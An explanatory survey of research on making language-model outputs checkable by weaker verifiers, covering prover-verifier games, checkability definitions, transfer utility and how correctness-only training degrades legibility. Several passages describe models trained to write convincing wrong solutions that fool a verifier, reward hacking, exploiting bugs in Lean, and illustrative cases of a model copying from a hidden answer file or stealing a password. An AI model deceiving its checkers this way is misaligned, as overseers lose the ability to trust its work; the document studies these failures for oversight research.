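# Training AI models to give answers people can check, with and without correct-answer labels

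## The problem of checking a model's work

Language models now write mathematical solutions, computer programs, legal arguments and research plans, and a person or another program must judge whether the work is correct. Some outputs are much easier to judge than others. Legibility is how well a reader of limited ability and time can tell from an output whether it is correct. Researchers have tried to train models to produce legible outputs, mainly by having a strong model write solutions that a weaker checker must judge. The best-studied version of this training requires problems whose correct answers the developers already have, but they have no such answers for many of the tasks people most want help with.

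OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a children's word problem that illustrates the difference between a right answer and a checkable one. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? A clear solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. Anyone who can multiply can check both steps in a few seconds.

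Compare a solution made up for illustration:

> Take 15 on 3, equivalently 50 less the 5 that the ninth part leaves; 9 recurs under both, so the fivefold and the threefold agree up to order. Reverse: 45, 9, 3, and 135 over 3 again. Answer: 45.

A model's solution can reach the right answer and say nothing plainly false, yet be no help in checking that answer, because a reader can confirm it only by solving the problem again from scratch.

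OpenAI also prints two wrong solutions from a model it had rewarded for making convincing errors. One gets Shawna's age right but then calculates 5 × 9 as 36. The other calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both are laid out like good solutions, restating each fact before using it and ending with the answer on its own line. The error in the second solution is harder to catch because every multiplication is correct. The first multiplication uses the wrong numbers, which a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss.

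If that solution had then multiplied 15 by three instead of five, it would have reached the right answer, 45, even though it got Shawna's age wrong along the way.

### How a model learns from an answer key

A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, using what it learned from a very large body of text to estimate what should come next. Models solve many problems more accurately when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that a chain of thought can also justify the answer, but that readers won't necessarily be able to follow it. The steps can help the model reach a correct answer without showing a reader why it is correct.

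Developers improve these models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, describes the idea as checking the outcome and not the steps that led to it, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether a code patch passes its tests.

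For the word problem, the score can come from an automatic grader. The grader needs a ground-truth label, which is a trusted record of the correct answer, in this case the number 45. Kirchner and colleagues used SymPy, a software library for symbolic algebra, to compare the model's final answer with the label. If $x$ is the problem, $z$ the model's solution and $y(x)$ the recorded answer, the grader computes

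$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } z \text{ equals } y(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only the last line of $z$ affects the score. The clear solution, the unreadable one, and the one that reaches 45 with Shawna at 15 all score 1. The solutions ending in 36 and 75 score 0, however well they read. Training on this score alone therefore rewards a model for right answers, but not directly for solutions that a reader could check.

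Where developers have no answer key, they commonly use a reward model, a second neural network trained on human ratings to predict how highly people would rate an output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with a fixed program that compares answers. The program has no learned scoring to exploit, so the remaining danger is an output that passes the check without being correct, such as code that takes advantage of gaps in its tests. A reward model makes errors of its own, and if a developer trains a model hard against it, the model's outputs can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call this failure reward hacking or "goodharting". For example, an inaccurate reward model would probably overrate a fluent solution that ends in a wrong answer.

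The guide's case for fixed checkers seems right for final answers. But it overrates them for judging whole solutions, because a perfect grader with a perfect label still gives full marks to the working that gets Shawna's age wrong, since its final answer is correct.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

The guide lists the fields in which a program can determine whether an answer is correct: mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games with a winner. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses symbols to contrast these fields with others. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method just described.) In the listed fields, training can use a function $V(x,y)$ that returns 0 or 1 for an output $y$ to a request $x$. In creative writing or summarisation, people care about a quality $Q(x,y)$ that nobody can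 compute directly.

Research plans are among the tasks that have no answer key, because there is no single correct plan to compare them against. Suppose a school authority asks a model how to find out whether free breakfasts improve attendance. One sound plan would randomly choose which schools start this year and which start next year. Another would compare schools that have adopted the breakfasts with carefully matched schools that have not. The two plans would have almost no sentences in common, and either could be the better choice, depending on the budget and what the schools will accept. A bad plan might look much like the second one but fail to mention that schools that volunteer for a new programme may have been improving anyway.

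Carrying out the plan would not easily supply the missing label either. The study might take two years, and even then chance could lead a poor design to the right answer or make a good one miss a small effect.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the general difficulty similarly: many outputs can be valid, an output can satisfy some parts of a request and fail others, and no single criterion measures success. Tasks with many acceptable outputs and no reliable answer key are called open-ended. Other examples are legal arguments and policy analyses.

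Not all mathematics is easy to check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge named First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that, unlike short-answer mathematics, each problem requires a complete argument in a specialised field, and that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. When a model is asked to prove a given statement, it already knows what the final line should be, so reaching that line doesn't show that the proof is correct. The argument is all the model has to supply, so being able to check it matters more than it does for a sum.

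Reviewers of such arguments have long relied on indirect signs of quality, including good writing. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, UCLA mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and stressed the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. He thinks the models are better at sounding right than at being right. He said this in early 2026, and the models have become much stronger since, but his point about the signal does not depend on how often they err, because polished prose is little help in judging an argument if correct and incorrect arguments both have it.

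### Why the checker is usually weaker than the system

The reviewer of a model's work is often less capable than the model at the task being reviewed, partly because people have limited time and experts are few and expensive. Developers already use language models to judge the outputs of other models because there are too many for people to review, and small models cost less to run than large ones. If only an equally powerful system could competently judge a powerful one, people would need some way to check the judge before trusting it.

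Kirchner and colleagues assume a checker that could not produce the solution unaided, and they study small models partly as stand-ins for human reviewers. They draw a comparison with courts, which must publish written opinions so that people who did not hear the case can examine the reasons. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* starts from the same concern, that as models grow more capable, less capable systems must still be able to check their outputs easily.

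Any such arrangement relies on the hypothesis that judging a solution is easier than finding one. This is often true. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a huge amount of work, while multiplying two proposed factors to confirm them is quick. But whether the hypothesis holds depends on how the solution is written as well as on the problem. The made-up solution about Shawna's father takes at least as much effort to judge as the problem takes to solve, so having it doesn't help a weak checker.

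Mathematicians met an extreme form of the gap on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. No human could digest that much. He did not release the version in ordinary language, which he later said runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 21 November, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said that it had "full confidence" in the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimates that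 humans will probably take years to understand it (Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

One encouraging part of the episode is that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, can check Claude's work despite having nothing like Claude's ability to find proofs. It can do this because the work is in a form that suits it. Legibility depends on the reader, and a person could not hope to check the 17 million lines that the kernel can check almost perfectly.

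The kernel's verdicts also appear to be quite reliable. Aaronson notes that by late November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. He adds that Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the use of several independent checkers on the Riemann proof. This makes an undetected bug less likely in that case.

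Even when a computer checks a proof, people still have to read some of the work themselves. Five physicists reviewed an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. They found that a computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but not whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof then passed (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). A related problem arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the verified code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics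 does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but the computer check does not cover the paper's argument, which a mathematician would read to learn why the result holds.

There is no equivalent of the kernel for the breakfast study, or for most of what people ask of language models. The claims are in ordinary language and rest on facts about the world, and some depend on judgement. To check such work, people will have to read it, perhaps with the help of a weaker model they have reason to trust.

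### Two questions

The first question is whether training can make a model's outputs checkable when the developers already know the correct answers. Grade-school mathematics is convenient for testing this because labels show which solutions end in the right answer, so an experimenter can count a checker's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with the labels. Kirchner and colleagues worked in this setting, training a large model against a small one with a label for every training problem. They left the case of few or no labels to future work.

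The other question is whether any success carries over to tasks where nobody knows the answers. A checker that accepts the solution ending in 75 is easy to correct when a label gives the correct answer, 45. Without the label, a training procedure that rewards whatever the checker accepts would reward that solution too, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

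## What makes an output legible, and how legibility is measured

To show that training has made a model's solutions more legible, researchers need a testable definition of legibility. Kirchner and colleagues give the most exact one, a formal property they call checkability, which combines completeness and soundness. Both come from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies what a limited checker can safely accept from a powerful prover it does not trust.

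The prover $\pi$ is the model that writes solutions, and $\pi(x)$ is its solution to problem $x$. It belongs to a family $\mathcal{H}$ of models, such as those of a given size and design that a developer could train with given methods. The verifier $v$ takes a problem and a solution and returns a convincingness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the solution's answer is to be correct. The prover is checkable by this verifier if both conditions hold for every problem in the set $\mathcal{X}$.

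Completeness requires the prover to solve every problem and the verifier to give each of those solutions full marks:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ v(x,\pi(x)) = 1, \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Soundness requires the verifier to give zero to any incorrect solution that any prover in the family would write, including a prover trained to deceive it:

$$\text{if }\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \ \text{ then }\ v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0, \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \mathcal{H} \text{ and every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

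Completeness and soundness are each easy to meet alone. A verifier that accepts everything satisfies completeness if the prover is always right, and one that rejects everything is sound. When both conditions hold, acceptance is informative because the verifier would have rejected a wrong solution.

How checkable an output is therefore depends on the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution that their small verifier scored highly, though hardly any adult would. The problem asks how many trees Bart needs if he burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February and gets 75 logs from each tree. The correct answer is eight, but the solution gives November 11 days, subtracts them from February's 28 to get 14, and concludes that Bart needs 17 trees. Many people in a hurry would miss the error in another solution the verifier scored highly, which divides 1,150 square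 feet by 400 to get 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, and so concludes that four gallons are needed instead of three.

Legibility is also relative to a family of provers. Kirchner and colleagues chose this restriction because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a known size, architecture and training, so the verifier only has to be reliable against the kind of model that will be answering. A favourable result therefore doesn't automatically apply to a later, larger model.

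No real pair of neural networks will satisfy either formula exactly. In their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions, and a low false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts). They estimate this rate by training provers for a limited time to attack the verifier. An untried attack could still succeed, so these tests can show that a verifier is unsound but can't show that it is sound.

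### Whether a checkable prover must always be right

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee object, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, to making correctness part of completeness. A model can get some problems wrong while giving clear and checkable proofs for the rest, and they think this is the realistic case. Their completeness condition applies only where the prover is right:

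$$\text{if }\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \ \text{ then }\ v(x,\pi(x)) = 1, \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Suppose a model solves 90 problems out of 100, and the verifier accepts those 90 solutions and rejects the other 10. The original definition counts this as a failure of completeness. Under Kim and Lee's definition, completeness holds, and the 90% is a separate measure of accuracy.

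The objection seems right. Nobody who relies on that verifier is ever misled, yet the original formula doesn't distinguish the model from one whose correct solutions nobody can check. But a model that never solves anything satisfies the weaker condition automatically, so a completeness figure means little without the accuracy beside it. The dispute matters less for measurement than for theory, since Kirchner and colleagues' practical version already treats the prover's success rate and the verifier's acceptance of correct solutions as separate quantities.

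Kim and Lee also make soundness stricter by requiring the verifier to reject every possible incorrect solution, not only those that one family of models would write.

### Hard cases for the definition

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the example of the one-line output "the answer is 5". It is short and contains no repetition or changes of direction, but it shows no reasoning. The definition correctly classifies it as illegible, because a verifier that can't solve the problem can't tell "the answer is 5" from "the answer is 6". The verifier is unsound if it accepts both and incomplete if it rejects both. Whether a one-line output is legible depends on the problem, though. "The factors are 101 and 103" is also one line, and anyone with a calculator can check it.

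Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face as a task their approach does not suit. A woman who picks out her brother in a photograph is almost certainly right, but she could not write a paragraph that would let a stranger confirm it. Their mother could check her answer because she can recognise him herself. Better writing would be unlikely to help the stranger, but a passport photograph might, which suggests that some outputs become checkable only when they come with another kind of evidence.

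The definition handles a right answer reached by a wrong step less well. The solution that makes Shawna 15 and her father 45 counts as correct, so a verifier that accepts it satisfies the definition. If the honest prover writes that solution, completeness requires the verifier to accept it, and a careful verifier that rejected it for the mistake would count as faulty. Kim and Lee's version has the same defect. Fixing it would require someone to judge the steps as well as the answer.

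Kirchner and colleagues asked their human judges whether the whole solution was valid, which is a stricter standard than the one in their formula. They also told the judges to be lenient about language, but it is not always clear whether a flaw lies in a solution's language or in its validity. For example, the solution to their sample task, a sum about the weights of several animals, reaches the right total of 260 pounds after stating that "the pink frog is a green toad".

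The last case is a verifier strong enough to solve the problem itself. It can ignore the working, compute the answer and compare it with the prover's, so every output is checkable, including the unreadable solution about Aliya's family. Kim and Lee call a prover checkable if *there exists* a verifier that meets the two conditions. A perfect judge of final answers always exists as a mathematical function, and it meets both conditions whatever the prover writes. Taken literally, their definition therefore makes every prover checkable. It can distinguish checkable provers from uncheckable ones only if the verifier comes from a limited class, as it does in their experiments.

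A statement about legibility is useful only if it specifies the verifier and how well that verifier does unaided. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover against a verifier of the same size, the solutions were accurate but people found them hard to judge. This is some evidence that the choice of verifier matters in practice, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

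### Properties that are easy to confuse with legibility

Several other properties sound like legibility and often accompany it. For each property, the table gives an example of an output that has it but isn't legible, and one that is legible but lacks it. Most of the examples are made up.

| Property | What it concerns | Present, but the output is not legible | Absent, but the output is legible |
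|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Whether a reader can follow the text | A fluent paragraph claims that breakfasts raised attendance in 400 schools, and gives no source | A long Lean proof, which the kernel can check and a person can't follow |
| Persuasiveness | Whether a reader comes to believe the answer | The tidy solution that makes Shawna's father 75 | The solution with 5 × 9 = 36, which a reader can see is wrong |
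| Explainability | Whether people can find out how the model reached its output | Researchers trace a date to two conflicting web pages the model had learned from, and still don't know the date | A sealed program returns two factors, which anyone can multiply |
| Faithfulness | Whether the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer | A model truthfully writes that it guessed option B | A model remembers the answer 45, then writes out the two multiplications as if it had used them |
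| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning | A model writes that it will copy from a hidden answer file, on a problem that no reader can solve | A short, clear program from a model whose reasoning never mentions the password it stole |

Persuasiveness is the most dangerous of these to confuse with legibility. A convincingness score measures how strongly a solution persuades a particular verifier, so it is evidence of correctness only as far as that verifier is sound. A higher score after training may mean that the solutions are easier to check, or that the model has learned which errors the verifier misses.

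Researchers also use these words differently, which causes confusion. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define legibility as whether a person can read and follow a model's reasoning. They count even confused or mistaken reasoning as legible if it meets this test, so their term corresponds to readability in the table. Kim and Lee use "faithful" for a model that rewrites solutions and keeps the original answer. "Answer-preserving" is a better term, since the model could keep the answer but invent an entirely new way to reach it.

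Faithfulness in the usual sense is difficult to measure because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with what the model wrote. Measuring legibility doesn't require that comparison, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish legibility from explainability.

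### Human judges and AI graders

Timed human judgement matches the definition of legibility most closely. Kirchner and colleagues showed contractors right and wrong solutions, gave them 45 seconds for each, and recorded how often and how quickly they judged correctly. Because some of the solutions are wrong, a writing style that persuades people whether or not the solution is correct will not score well.

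Overall accuracy can hide whether judges are accepting wrong solutions or rejecting right ones. On an even mixture, judges who accept all the right solutions and half the wrong ones are 75% accurate, but so are judges who accept half the right solutions and none of the wrong ones. Only the first group is being fooled, so a study should report the two kinds of error separately. The method is also expensive, and the experimenter has to know the right answers.

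Emmons and colleagues replace the human reader with a language model. This grader scores a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility (how readable it is) and coverage (whether it includes every step a person would need to reach the answer). They grade only correct answers to difficult problems, because on easy problems the model may not have needed the reasoning it wrote, and including wrong answers would mix up clarity with ability.

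The researchers tested the grader by damaging good reasoning in known ways. Encoding the text, rewriting it in a fictional language, or swapping words for nonsense cut the legibility score from near 100% to between 0 and 50%. Deleting steps lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high. They then graded five models on hard tests, and all five scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage.

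With scores that high, the grader reveals little about which of today's models is easiest to check, but it would probably detect if a new training method made a model's reasoning collapse into gibberish. Emmons and colleagues want it to provide this kind of early warning. A high coverage score also doesn't mean that a reader can check the answer. Under one of the grader's rules, reasoning that admits to a random guess on a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage. That is a fair reward for candour, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the guess was right.

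Two other measures from 2025 appear to have a similar scope, judging by Roytburg and colleagues' brief descriptions. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* uses an AI judge to look for meaningless text. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, asks people to rate whether they can interpret the reasoning. A rating of this kind measures how clear the text seems to a reader, and the solution ending in 75 seems perfectly clear.

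### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues measure how well a weak model can use a stronger model's reasoning, which they call transfer utility. They cut a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer) after every third sentence and have the weak model finish the problem from each partial trace. The weak model should start succeeding early if the trace spells out its steps, but get stuck if the trace skips steps that only a strong model could fill in.

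The study tested 12 openly available reasoning models on three datasets: 5,000 competition problems from MATH, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. This produced 84,396 traces. Transfer utility uses only the roughly 63,500 traces that reached the right answer. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion.

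Let $\mu_T(k)$ be the share of cases in which the weak models answer correctly after seeing the first $k$ per cent of model $T$'s traces, where $k$ runs from 2 to 100 in steps of 2. First-order transfer utility is the average over all the cut-off points $K_T$ with data:

$$\text{FOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|K_T|}\sum_{k\in K_T}\mu_T(k)$$

For example, if a weak model fails after seeing 25% and 50% of a trace but succeeds after 75% and 100%, the trace averages 0.5 over those four points.

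This average has an obvious weakness, which is that a trace can score well by announcing the answer in its first line. Second-order transfer utility is meant to catch that. Let $h_{T,W}(k)$ be the share of traces for which weak model $W$ first succeeds at point $k$, let $K$ be the full set of 50 points, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of weak models. Then

$$\text{SOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{W\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{-\sum_{k\in K}h_{T,W}(k)\log h_{T,W}(k)}{\log|K|}$$

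The numerator is the entropy of the first successes, a measure of how spread out they are. The score is 0 if they all come at the same point and 1 if they are spread evenly over all 50 points. Because the score pools many traces, a model that gives the answer away at a random place in each trace would score highly, even though none of its traces builds up gradually.

Transfer utility has the advantage of testing what a reader can do with the text instead of how clear the text seems. But finishing a solution and checking one are different tasks. Suppose a trace searches at length for the factors of a large number and gives them in its last line. A weak model can do little with the first 90% of the trace, so the trace gets a poor first-order score, even though checking the result takes one multiplication. The measure also covers only how useful correct traces are. It includes no adversary,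 so it doesn't test how easily an incorrect trace would get past the same reader.

### Accuracy and transfer utility in 12 models

Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility, but their results support only part of this claim. In the table, a length rank of 1 means the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy | Length rank | First-order transfer utility rank |
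|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The evidence supports the claim about efficiency well, at least for length. The six models with the shortest traces rank in the bottom six for transfer utility. The claim about performance is true of the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking is third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 is close behind it on both. Magistral-Small ranks last for transfer utility and in the middle for accuracy.

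Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 that they are unrelated. They calculate it over 36 points, one for each model on each dataset, which mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. The models average 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, but transfer utility is lower on MATH, so the difference between datasets alone makes the correlation more negative. Ranking the published scores within each dataset gives correlations of roughly −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With only 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

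Kimi-K2-Thinking seems to owe much of its lead to stating answers before the end of its traces. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the partial traces in which their detector found the answer, the model fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. With the same adjustment for all 12 models, the correlations become about −0.51 on MATH, −0.46 on GPQA and −0.01 on the LSAT. More accurate models may therefore leave out more of what a weak reader needs in mathematics and science, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. It also excludes the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

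GPT-OSS-120B's apparent legibility depends heavily on the measure. Emmons and colleagues' grader gives its reasoning 99.71% for legibility, but it ranks eleventh out of 12 here. Both results can be right, because its sentences may be readable while the steps between them are too large for a small model to follow.

### Predicting what a weak monitor catches

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak models can check reasoning. They showed the models complete traces, some right and some wrong, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

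They scored these monitors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags). Recall equals one minus the false acceptance rate. The table gives the correlation between a model's first-order transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's F1 on its traces, before and after adjusting for trace length. It covers 11 models because OpenReasoning-32B is missing from this test.

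| Dataset | Inserted errors | Adjusted for length | Natural errors | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +0.845 | +0.745 | +0.809 | +0.582 |
| LSAT | +0.664 | +0.482 | +0.591 | +0.082 |
| GPQA | +0.064 | −0.173 | −0.709 | −0.436 |

The relationship is strong on mathematics and weaker on the logic puzzles. For inserted errors in the puzzles, it comes entirely from precision, because Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces with high transfer utility but did not catch more of the errors. For someone worried about wrong answers getting through, catching more errors would be more valuable than raising fewer false alarms.

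The result for mathematics also depends on the monitor. According to the paper's text, it holds for all three monitors tested, but for Llama-3.2-1B on inserted errors the correlation with F1 is −0.609. That monitor performed worse than chance on the task, so the negative correlation may reflect its poor performance more than the traces. Roytburg and colleagues caution that their findings are correlations, and that training a model for higher transfer utility might not make it easier to monitor.

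Phi-3-Mini's results on MATH support the idea that judging can be easier than solving. It solves 21% of the problems unaided, but its accuracy as a judge, averaged across right and wrong traces, is 87% when the errors are inserted and 79% when they are natural. Guessing would give 50%. On GPQA it solves slightly more questions unaided, 27%, but its accuracy as a judge is only 57% with inserted errors and 54% with natural ones.

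Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the factual knowledge a monitor needs. A monitor can redo a line of algebra from the trace alone, but to catch a misstated property of a molecule, it must already know the chemistry. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the second-highest transfer utility on GPQA. But on the hard questions that it and most of the other models got wrong, neither Phi-3-Mini nor OLMo-3-7B, the largest of the three monitors, flagged any of Kimi's traces.

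## How training only for correct answers makes solutions harder to check

When a reward depends only on the final answer, it shapes the rest of a solution indirectly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes a training method in which a model writes 16 solutions to the same problem. Each solution $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the method converts the rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training makes each solution more or less likely:

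$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and four of the 16 solutions are right. The mean score is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole solution, so training reinforces an unreadable solution as strongly as a clear one if both end in the right answer.

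Training for correct answers reinforces a writing habit if solutions with that habit are right more often than the others, whether it helps or hinders a reader. Writing out each multiplication probably prevents mistakes, and it also makes the work easier to check. Solving the problem three times might prevent mistakes too, but it triples the amount to read. If the model can skip a step and still get the answer, it gets no extra reward for writing the step down.

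Developers often limit these changes by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind. Because their starting model had already had some training on human-written derivations, the penalty indirectly favoured readable solutions, but a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

### A model trained only for correctness

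Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. At around 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length allowed. Presumably many were cut off before stating an answer.

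The researchers gave reviewers 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from before this training, from step 3,000 and from step 7,000. The reviewers could reliably tell right from wrong in the earliest solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with those from the trained model. OpenAI reports that reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

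Legibility seems to have declined gradually. Kirchner and colleagues write that they could have stopped training at a less accurate but more legible checkpoint, though they knew of no principled way to choose one. A developer tracking only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the model from step 3,000 to the one from step 7,000.

Some of the reviewers' extra errors may have come from length alone. Someone with 45 seconds might not finish a solution that works through the problem three times, even if every sentence is clear. With ten minutes, they might find the repetition useful, since three methods that agree are some evidence for the answer. Legibility as defined here takes the reader's limited time into account, so the result still counts as a loss of legibility, but the loss would probably be smaller for a reader with more time.

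The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is worrying because those are the solutions readers most need to check. If a model is right 99% of the time on a type of problem, a reader can accept its answers with little checking, but if it is right half the time, the reader depends on the written solution to judge whether the answer is right.

Harder problems may account for part of this pattern. The study left out problems for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. As a model improves, it solves more of the easy problems in every sample, so the problems that remain tend to be harder. Reviewers might have done worse on later solutions even if the writing had not changed. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline, given how unintelligible the researchers found the later solutions.

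### Private reasoning and delivered answers

The model in this experiment wrote a single text that served as both its reasoning and its solution. Many later models first write a long reasoning trace, which the user may never see, and then a separate answer. An unreadable trace is a problem for a developer who wants to monitor the model's reasoning, or for a weaker model that has to check it. It isn't necessarily a problem for the user if the answer contains an argument the user can check.

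Kirchner and colleagues measured how legible models' final solutions were. Most of the evidence on newer models is about their reasoning traces, so it can show whether the traces also become less legible, but not whether users find the answers harder to check.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero closely resembles Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model but is much larger. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The company skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

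A model that never had readable examples to imitate might write badly for that reason alone. DeepSeek tested the language problem more carefully on a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, that had learned from the same readable examples as the company's main model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained it with and without an additional reward for staying in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

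For example, a 200-word trace that should be in English but contains 30 Chinese words would earn 0.85. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without this reward and remained stable with it. Adding the reward made results slightly worse on a coding test and left them about the same in mathematics.

This is good evidence that training for correct answers can make a model's writing less readable, and that a direct reward can protect at least one part of readability with little downside. That part is narrow, though, because the unreadable solution about Shawna's father is entirely in English and would still earn the full language reward.

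Reasoning can also drift towards a more widely read language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes models whose accuracy improves under this kind of training while their reasoning shifts into the language that dominates their training data, often English. Adding a reward for staying in the prompt's language only partly helps. The shift might make the reasoning easier for English speakers to read, but someone who asked in a less common language might not be able to follow it at all.

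### When a model does not need its reasoning

If the reward affects reasoning only through accuracy, reasoning should remain informative where the model needs it to get the answer and become less informative elsewhere. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small openly available model, on 40 types of reasoning task and rewarded it only for the outcome.

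To test whether a trace contained enough information, researchers removed its final answer and had a second model, GPT-4o mini, predict the answer from the rest. The model did this twice, once with the original question and once without it. If the two predictions matched, the trace counted as sufficient. On 17 of the 40 tasks, sufficiency fell during training.

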